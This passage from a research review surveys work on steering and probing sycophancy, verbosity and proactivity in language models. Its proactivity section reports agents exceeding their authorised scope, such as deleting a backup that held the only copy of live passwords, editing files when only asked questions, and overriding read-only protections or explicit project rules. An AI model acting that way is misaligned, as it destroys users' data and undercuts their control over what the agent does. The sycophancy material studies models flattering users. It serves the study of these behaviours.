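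Pandey also studied agreement on contested questions with no factual answer. Many of the same heads were involved, but this behaviour had a different direction, nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14).

### Redundancy

In models with 70 billion parameters, silencing Pandey's shared heads no longer gave clear evidence that sycophancy depended on them. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the model can do the same job. With redundancy, adding a signal can cause sycophancy even if removing that signal doesn't prevent it. For example, suppose a model agrees with the user whenever a + b exceeds 0.5, where different layers write a and b. Both are 0 in a neutral reply and 1 in a sycophantic one. Adding 1 to a makes the neutral reply sycophantic, but setting a to 0 in the sycophantic reply leaves it sycophantic, because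 b is still 1.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found this kind of asymmetry in Gemma-2-9B. They used system prompts to create personas with three "modes" of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. These labels describe the prompted personas, and the researchers do not claim that the model has such motives. The three personas and a neutral assistant responded to the same 948 situations. The researchers subtracted the neutral activations from each persona's and found the eight directions that captured most of the variation in the differences.

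They then added each mode's average difference, restricted to those eight directions, to neutral runs. In a separate test, they removed the directions from runs with the persona:

| Mode | Behavioural shift recovered by adding | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 86% | 6.3% |
| Approval-seeking | 98% | 0.8% |
| Conflict avoidance | 40% | 1.2% |

The two columns have different scales. The first is a share of the change in behaviour that the full persona prompt produced. The second comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far an edit moves the model's probabilities for the next token:

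(D for the chosen directions − D for random directions)/(D for the whole layer − D for random directions)

A value of 100% would mean that removing eight directions disrupted the model as much as wiping out the entire layer. Sycophancy could therefore still change noticeably at a value below 7%.

Jain and colleagues also made each removal at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, so the persona's instructions could still reach later layers through earlier tokens. Their result is good evidence that such local removal isn't enough to suppress these modes, but removal at every layer, as in Joad and colleagues' refusal experiments, might have worked better.

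Probes distinguished the three modes perfectly from layer 14, while a classifier given only the replies was 57.8% accurate, but the probes could have detected the different system prompts. Without personas, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy on situations the researchers designed to evoke each mode, though those situations may also have differed in subject matter. The modes shared a dominant direction and differed mainly along weaker ones, so a single vector could raise or lower all three.

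How well a vector induces sycophancy is a poor guide to how well it suppresses it. Subtracting the vector can fail because other components carry the same information, and it can appear to succeed because the evaluation covers only one behaviour. A thorough test would intervene at several layers or on the relevant heads, then measure pushback, stated opinions and praise separately, along with agreement when the user is right. Even a large fall in sycophancy may leave the underlying components in place. Sycophancy fell tenfold when Meta updated the post-training of Llama-3.1-70B to produce Llama-3.3-70B, but Pandey found that the shared heads persisted.

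### Side effects of suppression

Some vectors reduce sycophancy without any sycophancy data in their construction. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, each of which was the difference between a model playing the role and the same model as its usual assistant. They compared these with a targeted vector, computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. The main score was

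log p(answer matching the user's opinion) − log p(other answer)

The researchers also recorded how often the model preferred the user's answer:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Score, average of the three roles | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Score, average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Sycophantic choices, targeted vector | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
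| Sycophantic choices, average of the three roles | −9.2 points | −13.0 points |

The role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's score reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. When measured by the models' actual choices, they slightly outperformed the targeted vector in Gemma but achieved only about 62% of its effect in Qwen. Results from the random vectors also show that much of the change in Qwen's score may be a general response to disturbance.

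The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. This is another case of different vectors having similar effects, as Venkatesh and Kurapath would predict. The roles' names were an unreliable guide to their vectors' effects. Steering towards a "Contrarian" role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but steering away from that role reduced it in Qwen. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy.

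To check whether the steered model simply disagreed with everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it answered correctly every time, including when the user was right. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three answers were unclear. The targeted vector also scored 16 out of 16, so the full version of *Playing Devil's Advocate* withdraws an earlier abstract's claim that this accuracy was an advantage over targeted steering. The test is also small. A model that got 17% of such claims wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

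Suppression can also change the tone of a reply while leaving its facts correct. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The vectors represent emotion concepts, and the researchers stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

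The "loving" vector was especially active in the overly supportive parts of replies to users with implausible beliefs. Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. Subtracting them reduced it but made replies harsher.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely explained how coincidence and selective memory could create that impression. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at a tenth of the average length of the activations, the model encouraged the user to paint with intention and not to fear the gift. When they subtracted the same vector, the model rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. Subtracting "calm" at that strength produced a profane reply that called the user psychotic and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. That reply would count as a success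 in an evaluation that measured only agreement with the user's belief.

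## Verbosity: length, padding and long reasoning

Anyone can count the tokens in a reply, so verbosity looks easier to study than sycophancy. But a long reply isn't necessarily a padded one, and three quantities are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the reply | A user asks for a 500-word cover letter and gets 500 words. The reply is long but has no excess. |
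| Wordiness | Length beyond the shortest adequate reply | A user asks which year the Titanic sank and gets 60 words about the voyage. The reply is short but wordy. |
| Reasoning length | Tokens or steps before the final answer | A model works through forty lines of algebra, then answers "x = 7". The user may or may not see the algebra. |

A direction that predicts length may carry almost no information about wordiness. Suppose half of a set of requests need 20 tokens and half need 300. In each group, the model adds 10 tokens of padding to half of its replies and 50 to the rest. The variance of reply length is then

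140² + 20² = 19,600 + 400 = 20,000

Padding contributes only 400 of the variance in length, or 2%. A probe that detected only the length each request needed would still explain the other 98%.

### Predicting length before the model writes

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict the length of a reply from the activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the pretrained models they were based on. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths in the chat models and more weakly in the pretrained ones. The probes also worked on a second set of prompts, but less accurately. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, most of the estimates had little relation to the actual lengths.

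These probes were small neural networks, so they could have combined several features of the activations in ways that no single direction captures. They could also have learned to predict reply length from the prompt's subject and wording, since a request for an essay usually leads to a longer reply than a request to name a capital city.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used purely linear probes and compared one of them with a prediction from the prompt's text. This probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted the total length of the reply, T. Another read each token of the reply and predicted how many were left, which at token t is T − t. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, these were the average errors in predicting T:

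| Basis of the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same median length for every problem | 58.7 |
| The prompt's length and vocabulary | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the prompt's last token | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other replies to the same problem | 34.8 |

No prediction from the prompt could do much better than the last row, because the model chose its tokens partly at random and so wrote solutions of different lengths to the same problem. Length and vocabulary account for half of the probe's advantage over the median. The other half suggests that the activations contain further information about solution length, though a better analysis of the text might account for some of it.

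Activations during the reply often added information about how many tokens remained. Making a new prediction at each token gave an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the first probe's prediction on the same problems. Across three models and seven datasets, the new predictions were better by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases.

A probe trained to predict reply length on one kind of task could fail on another. In two of the datasets, the prompts told the model to count up or down to a given number, which fixed the length of the reply. Probes trained on these tasks did not beat the median on ordinary questions in any of 22 comparisons. They may just have read the target number from the activations. Probes trained on ordinary questions did better on datasets they had not been trained on, beating the median in 29 of 44 comparisons.

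The results also leave out replies that were unfinished after 1,024 tokens. These made up about a third of Llama's replies on the dataset with the longest reasoning, so the evidence is most limited for the longest replies.

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) found that a reply's expected length and its length so far become readable from a model's activations at different depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, activations at the first token of a reply barely predicted its eventual length in the early layers, but became predictive from around layer 10. At the last token, the length of the finished reply was readable by layer 2, perhaps because models keep track of each token's position.

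They also trained four models solely to count the words in their own replies. This barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. Rewarding models for replies of the right length worked much better, and training them to count first added another 3.9 points on average.

### Steering the remaining length

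Merzouk and colleagues then tested whether their direction could change length as well as predict it. Their second probe read all the layers at once, so they split its weights into one vector per layer and scaled each vector to length 1. They added α times the vector at every token while Llama-3.1-8B solved the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. At layer 24, the results were:

| Steering strength α | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
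|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 111 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 | 741 |
| Typical length relative to no steering | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 2.99 |
| Replies cut off at 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 58.0% |

As steering increased from −8 to +8, the mean reply length rose steadily from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The researchers checked the quality of the text by calculating its average −log p per token under the unsteered model, where higher values mean less probable text. The average was at most 0.31 in that range, compared with 0.18 for unsteered text. At +12, more than half of the replies never finished.

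The researchers did not measure task accuracy, so a solution that became 35% shorter may have lost padding or a step it needed. They also chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results for three layers. At layer 16, 67.1% of replies reached the cutoff with a strength of +4, while the same strength at layer 8 made replies shorter.

They also didn't try random directions. Positive and negative steering had opposite effects at layer 24, which is some evidence against a general disturbance, but a random vector might do that too. And because they added the direction without trying to remove it, the experiment doesn't show that Llama normally relies on it to determine when to stop.

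### Vectors for brevity and sentence limits

In the earlier paper *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used instructions instead of measured lengths. They compared the activations at the end of a request with and without an added instruction, such as "The answer should be brief" or "Provide a long answer". Averaging the differences gave one vector for conciseness and another for verbosity.

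Adding more of the conciseness vector made the replies of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, progressively shorter, even with no length instruction in the prompt. One request was for a film plot with a dream, fist fighting and superpowers:

| Steering strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 15 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Words | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |

At the highest strength, the model wrote the plot as a single grammatical sentence in which a girl dreams of a superpower, fights a rival and saves her village. Most of the lost text was story content. The vector controls how much the model writes, but this example doesn't suggest that it removes padding first.

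The conciseness vector also helped Phi-3 keep to explicit limits of one to five sentences. A similar vector from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B shortened the pretrained version's replies. So the pretrained model already responds to this direction, and post-training may change only how the model uses it.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for individual SAE features that correspond to sentence limits. Xie gave Gemma-2-9B the same requests with and without an instruction such as "Answer with exactly 3 sentences". Features 9214 and 2967 ranked among the five most active whether the limit was one, two or three sentences. They may therefore indicate that a limit exists, but not how long the reply should be.

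Xie left the instruction in the prompt and added one feature at a time. The best result came from feature 2967, whose automatic label describes programming and web development. In one of two sets of tests, it raised compliance with a four-sentence limit from 65.9% to 75.0% but made no difference for a two-sentence limit. The percentages correspond to 44 prompts, so the gain amounts to four replies.

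A difference-in-means vector for length had similarly small effects, but its cosine similarity with the SAE vector was only 0.10, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for instructions to write in capitals, in lower case or in JSON (a structured data format). Both results are weak evidence about verbosity, because a model can write exactly three sentences and still pad them.

### The limits of length steering

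In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested how far steering can change length before replies break down. They used four models, each in full precision and in two *quantised* forms, which save memory by storing weights less precisely. They computed length vectors from verbose and terse responses to the same prompts, then used these vectors to steer the models during step-by-step reasoning. They counted a reply as a failure if it was empty, became repetitive or had not ended after 2,048 tokens.

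Steering towards verbosity lengthened replies gradually at first. Qwen2.5-7B's median reply grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, replies grew rapidly and then failed to end. Bhandari and Wade excluded the failed replies from the medians, so the medians understate how much replies lengthened.

Steering towards brevity had a much narrower useful range. The table gives the greatest shortening before the models began to produce empty replies. The steering vectors had length 1, so dividing the strength by the average size of the activations shows how large the change was in relative terms:

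| Model | Greatest shortening | Steering strength | Average size of activations | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 30% | 6 | 9.4 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 15% | 25 | 267.1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 12% | 160 | 403.3 | 0.40 |

Gemma needed a steering strength forty times Mistral's, mainly because its activations are about forty times as large. Relative to activation size, the two models were steered nearly equally, but Mistral's replies shortened more than twice as much. Either length is harder to steer in Gemma, or the vector from Gemma was worse.

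The full-precision models failed in the same ways at similar strengths, so quantisation did not cause the breakdown. Their vectors were also almost parallel to those from the quantised models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945.

Merzouk and colleagues shortened Llama's solutions further, to 39% of their usual length, without producing runaway replies. But the shortened text was about three times as improbable by their measure (0.57 against 0.18), and they had no accuracy scores to show whether it still solved the problems. The task may also limit how far solutions can be shortened, since a worked solution needs its steps, whereas a film plot can be almost any length.

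Bhandari and Wade did measure accuracy on GSM8K, but only for lengthening. At strengths where replies rarely failed, the accuracy of the full-precision models fell by about 0.6 percentage points in Qwen, 2.1 in Gemma and Llama, and 2.3 in Mistral. In one quantised version of Llama, it fell by an average of 23.1 points, but the results varied greatly between repeated runs. Several of these figures are rough because the researchers interpolated between the strengths they tested.

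### Shorter and longer reasoning

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, measured accuracy while both shortening and prolonging the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. Their direction represents progress towards an answer, which is different from a count of tokens. They asked the model to label each step of its solution and to put a marker before the final answer. For each problem, they then compared the activation just before the answer marker with the activations just before the steps:

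s = average over steps k of (h_answer − h_k)

For example, suppose one entry of the activations is 0, 1 and 2 before the three steps of a solution, and 3 before the answer. The corresponding entry of s is the average difference, (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. Adding a multiple of s moves the activations towards their usual state before an answer, and subtracting it moves them away.

Adding the vector shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the reasoning longer. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by about 1%. Fewer than 1% of replies fell into repetitive loops at strengths up to 0.5. From about 0.8, the model often repeated the same steps, so it wrote more tokens without doing more useful reasoning.

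How longer reasoning affected accuracy also depended on how the researchers prolonged it. When they pushed the model away from finishing just as it was about to answer, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. When they inserted "Wait, let me double check" at the same place, accuracy fell by 30.5 points. Inserting it only into solutions that a probe had flagged as probably wrong reduced the loss to 0.7 points, so most of the loss came from disrupting solutions that needed no further checking.

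The steering in *VERS*, described in the section on caution, also shortened reasoning, with some loss of accuracy. It did so by making the model write fewer paragraphs of doubt, whereas Sun and colleagues made the model finish sooner. Neither study tested whether the model's final replies were padded.

### Separating padding from content

None of these vectors isolates padding. Merzouk and colleagues' vector reflects how much text remains, whether or not the user needs it. Stolfo and colleagues contrasted requests with and without an instruction, but the instruction changes what a model includes as well as how it phrases it. Bhandari and Wade matched the prompts but not the content of the responses. Sun and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of the same solution.

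A better contrast would hold the content fixed and vary only the padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote such pairs to test reward models, including the ten-word and forty-one-word answers about exercise. Researchers could run similar pairs through a chat model and compare the activations. But padded replies are also longer, so the difference in activations could still represent length alone.

To tell these apart, the experiment needs a third reply that is as long as the padded one but more informative:

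| Reply | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 4 | 40 |
| Padded | 4 | 100 |
| Detailed | 10 | 100 |

Researchers would subtract the activations for the concise reply from those for each of the others and average the differences over many questions. If the model represents only length, both averages should point the same way, with a cosine similarity near 1. Now suppose that it also represents padding, with one entry for each. The padded reply differs from the concise one by (60, 60), and the detailed reply by (60, 0). The cosine similarity is then

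(60 × 60)/(√(60² + 60²) × 60) = 0.71

Real replies would differ in other ways, such as subject matter and style, so the researchers would need to compare this similarity with values from random splits of the same type of reply. They would also need to test the direction on replies the model writes itself, because recognising padding in a finished text may involve different activations from producing it.

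Steering would test causally whether a direction represents padding or length. Subtracting a padding direction should reduce unnecessary tokens while leaving the number of useful facts about the same, whereas subtracting a length direction would reduce both. A token count alone can't distinguish these outcomes, and the one-sentence film plot would count as a complete success by that measure.

### Writing more when unsure

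Models might also write more when they are unsure. An unsure model might list several answers, restate the question or qualify every claim. If so, a direction computed from long and short replies could partly represent uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. Uncertainty might help to explain this, because an instruction to be brief doesn't supply the missing answer.

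Merzouk and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from 55 places where Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving GSM8K problems, usually to reconsider its work. At that word, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens, while at comparable points in other solutions it fell by 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B rarely makes mistakes on these problems, and it never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 solutions.

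The rise could mean that the activations reflect the extra work ahead, or the probe may just have learned to associate "Wait" with a high number, since a long stretch of text often follows the word. The probe also underestimated the remaining length in one example, predicting 277 tokens when the model went on to write about 800.

Longer solutions are also wrong more often. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama answered 75.4% of six-step problems correctly and 67.7% of seven-step problems. The number of steps alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.65. However, harder problems need more steps and lead to more mistakes, so this pattern would appear even if uncertainty had no effect on length. When the researchers balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, late activations still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, so the activations carry information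 about correctness that is distinct from length.

Comparing several replies to the same question would give a clearer answer, because the difficulty stays constant. Merzouk and colleagues have suitable data, with ten solutions to each of 1,319 problems. If uncertainty causes verbosity, the longer solutions to a given problem should be wrong more often. Replies should also contain more excess text on problems where a model's repeated answers disagree. Ji and colleagues used this disagreement, measured as entropy, as their measure of uncertainty.

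Uncertainty can't easily explain all verbosity. A model is probably sure that exercise is healthy, but it can still pad its answer when asked. Padding may also arise because reward models tend to give higher scores for features such as length. Both causes may operate, and they call for different treatment, because cutting padding makes a confident answer easier to read, while shortening an uncertain answer in the same way could remove the qualifications and leave only the guess.

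### Asking for brevity

Instructing a model to be brief is the simplest way to reduce verbosity, but the effect varies greatly between models. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 330 questions, with and without an instruction to answer completely in about 200 words. The instruction reduced tokens by 45.3% overall, but by 17.5% in Mistral-7B and 68.4% in Qwen2.5-3B.

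A rough calculation suggests that Mistral followed the instruction well and had less to cut. Its usual replies took 10.1 seconds at about 31 milliseconds per token, or roughly 320 tokens. Cutting 17.5% leaves about 265, and 200 English words are typically 260 to 270 tokens. A percentage reduction measures resistance only if the models start with similar amounts of excess text.

The shorter replies were slightly worse on average. A judge model's quality score fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, and the share of replies it marked as incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%. The rise in incomplete replies is uncertain because the judge agreed poorly with a human reader about missing information and flagged it too often.

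Alyosify and colleagues also combined the instruction with a method that makes a model more likely to stop at the end of a sentence once a reply gets long. The resulting replies scored 8.04, compared with 6.46 for the original replies cut off to achieve the same saving. However, they kept 37% of the original content, while the cut-off replies kept 58%. The models had written different, shorter answers rather than their usual ones with the padding removed.

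On one mathematics question, the combined method lengthened Mistral's answer from its usual 183 tokens to 260. A word limit can act as a target, so an instruction meant to reduce verbosity may lengthen replies that were already short.

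## Proactivity: acting without being asked

Proactivity matters most in *agents*, which are assistants that work through a task in several steps using *tools*, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. Suppose a user asks an agent, "Why does our website load so slowly?" At least four behaviours could count as proactive:

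| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Offering more than the user asked for | It explains that the images are too large, then offers to write a guide to compressing them. |
| Calling a tool | It runs a speed test before answering. |
| Acting instead of asking | The company has two websites, and the agent tests one without asking which the user means. |
| Exceeding the authorised scope | It deletes the largest images from the live website. |

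Most of the research on activations concerns tool calls and questions to the user. Some of it covers exceeding the authorised scope, but very little covers unrequested offers.

### Initiative and justification

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that proactivity has two dimensions. One is commitment, or how far an agent intervenes and changes things without an explicit request. The other is whether the agent understands the situation well enough to justify intervening. A suggestion based on poor understanding does little harm, but an irreversible action on the same basis can do a great deal. Kaur and colleagues also distinguish commitment from autonomy. An agent that suggests a change and one that makes it permanently may be about equally autonomous, yet their mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do.

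The argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but it matters for steering. Suppose activations have one entry for commitment and another for understanding. Subtracting (1, 0) would lower only commitment, which would reduce justified and unjustified actions alike. The agent might stop deleting images but also stop running speed tests. Buchan found a similar problem with sycophancy, where steering against agreement also reduced agreement with facts.

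Even an agent with a good understanding needs permission to act. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without explicit or implicit authorisation in the prompt. Plans the agent never carries out don't count.

### How far instructions govern it

If agents exceed their authority because nobody told them its limits, a written statement of those limits should help. Qu and colleagues tested this in 76 scenarios with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run other companies' models. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. These are the shares of runs with at least one out-of-scope action:

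| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Without the statement, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five.

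When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, deleting the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. They treat the larger figures as an upper bound because they had picked the 76 scenarios by hand. They also point out that a statement of scope changes the task, because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of inferring what the user would allow. A low rate with the statement is therefore weak evidence of how the agent treats unstated limits.

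The software around the model mattered even more. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent framework that pauses for confirmation before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. About a quarter of the flagged runs in a hand-checked sample were false alarms, so these rates are probably somewhat too high, but the gap is far too large for false alarms to explain. If the framework controls which actions go ahead, a direction in the model's activations can account for only part of an agent's overeagerness.

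Lim and Neo tested whether agents would act when the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 coding sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some edits were minor, such as changes to comments or notes.

In another scenario, the agent needed to change a file marked read-only. All three models overrode the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. Lim and Neo then added a project rule prohibiting this. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, which suggests that they had treated the protection as a fault to fix. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions, at least some of them after acknowledging it. Its behaviour is therefore a clearer case of resistance to an instruction.

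### Asking the user or acting

Yap's March 2026 study looked inside Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B for five agent traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, adjustment to risk, and deference. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other meant to suppress it. Sparse autoencoders at nine places in the model then split the activation at the last token of each prompt into features. For each trait, Yap chose the autoencoder whose features best separated the two kinds of prompt and trained a linear probe on its features:

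prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here zⱼ is the activity of feature j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The probe learned to predict 1 for prompts that bring out the trait and 0 for the others. To turn the probe into a steering vector, Yap multiplied each feature's direction dⱼ by its weight and added the results:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

For example, weights of 2 and −1 on features with directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give v = (2, −1, 1). Yap added v to the activation instead of changing the features themselves. This avoids the autoencoders' cut-off, which keeps only the 64 to 128 most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

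The test consisted of 50 tasks in coding, research, communication and data analysis. The model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector had these effects:

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the user per task | 1.04 | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
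| Other tool calls per task | 0.30 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Tasks with no tool calls | 38% | 22% | 30% | 36% | 100% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model almost stopped asking the user questions and made seven times as many other tool calls. Nearly half of its calls ran code, which it never did without steering. At a strength of 1, questions to the user also became more common, though the rise could be due to chance. The vector may therefore increase the use of every kind of tool at low strength and replace questions with actions only at higher strength.

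The effect depended on when Yap applied the vector. Adding it only while the model read the prompt reduced questions to 0.24 per task and raised other calls to 1.16. Adding it only while the model wrote had no clear effect. Yap concludes that whether the model asks or acts is determined before it starts writing. This may be specific to this model, because three quarters of its layers carry information forward in a running summary of the text, which the layers of most language models don't do.

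The persistence vector had the weakest probe of the five, and steering with it did not clearly increase the number of actions the model took on its own at any strength. Higher strengths suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. At a strength of 2, the model took fewer turns per task, the opposite of persistence. A better contrast might have found a persistence direction, so this result doesn't show that none exists.

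### One axis or five traits

Yap measured the effect of each vector on all five traits. The table gives the effects at a strength of 2, in standard deviations. It omits deference, which Yap measured as asking the user at least once, because that is the exact reverse of the first column:

| Vector added | Never asks the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
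|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Adjustment to risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model less likely to ask the user, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap therefore proposes a single "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting independently. The traits differ mainly in what the model does once it acts. For example, the autonomy vector led to a mixture of web searches and code, while the tool-use vector at a strength of 3 led to calls that were 88% web searches.

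The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that does nothing also never asks the user. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects in that column but hardly increased other tool calls. The evidence for a shared axis therefore comes mostly from the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which increased other calls by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations.

Adding the deference vector also had a puzzling effect: it should have made the model more deferential, but the model asked fewer questions. This may be because Yap's prompts defined deference as following instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions, none of which requires asking questions. It could also be that almost any strong disturbance makes this model ask less. Random vectors of the same length would have tested this, but all 35 steered conditions used one of the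 five trait vectors.

Even if the axis is real, it isn't a single direction in the activations. The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086. Most came from different layers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065. Yap suggests that different changes to the activations lead to the same behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath would predict. The tests show that one vector can move this model from asking to acting, but they give much weaker support for reducing five traits to one.

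*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, July 2026) compared asking the user with other tool calls more directly. The study had five models label each step of their work as reasoning, code, search or a question to the user. Each tool's vector was the average activation at the start of reasoning steps minus the average at the start of that tool's steps. Cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The vector for asking the user was less similar to the code and search vectors than those two were to each other.

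Similarities of this size need not mean that the tools share anything, because all the vectors start from the reasoning steps. If the average activations for reasoning, code and search were perpendicular and equally long, the two tool vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5:

(reasoning − code) · (reasoning − search) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The order of the similarities is therefore more informative than their size. It suggests that a model represents asking the user somewhat differently from calling other tools, even when the software treats both as tool calls.

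### A direction for calling tools

Tool calls are easier to study than proactivity in general because many models start them with a special marker. Researchers can measure the probability of that marker before the model writes anything.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues found a direction using pairs of prompts that differed in one word. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice, and computed the difference in mean activations from 300 of them, at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt.

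On the other 200 pairs, adding this vector to the "discuss" prompts raised the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered it from 100% to 0%. The logit of the marker was 25.11 for "discuss" prompts and 32.28 for "write" prompts. Adding the vector raised the first figure to 32.50, so it reproduced

(32.50 − 25.11)/(32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

of the difference that the verb made. Gong and colleagues describe the vector as both sufficient and necessary. But their test of necessity subtracted the whole vector, which pushes the activation towards "discuss". It didn't remove the component along the direction, so it is really a second test of sufficiency, in the opposite direction.

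The vector also worked on web searches, database queries and emails after the researchers adjusted its length. A random vector of equal length changed none of those decisions. Subtracting the original vector without adjusting its length stopped 93.1% of the calls that followed requests with no action verb, such as "Is it true that…?"

The vector was less effective in long telecoms conversations with at least 16 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, while adding it caused a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5%. The direction clearly affects tool calls in realistic sessions, but suppressing calls with it was harder than inducing them. Across seven models, the average of the two rates in these conversations ranged from 47.9% to 85.0%.

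Chen, Siu and colleagues found a similar direction without changing the wording of requests (*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, August 2026). They gave models a search tool, a calculator and a tool for running Python code, and compared the activations for questions where a tool call was likely with those where it was unlikely. Without steering, call rates in five models ranged from 7% to 83%. Subtracting twice the direction's vector reduced the rate to zero in all five, and adding the same amount raised it to 82% in Qwen3-4B and 100% in the others.

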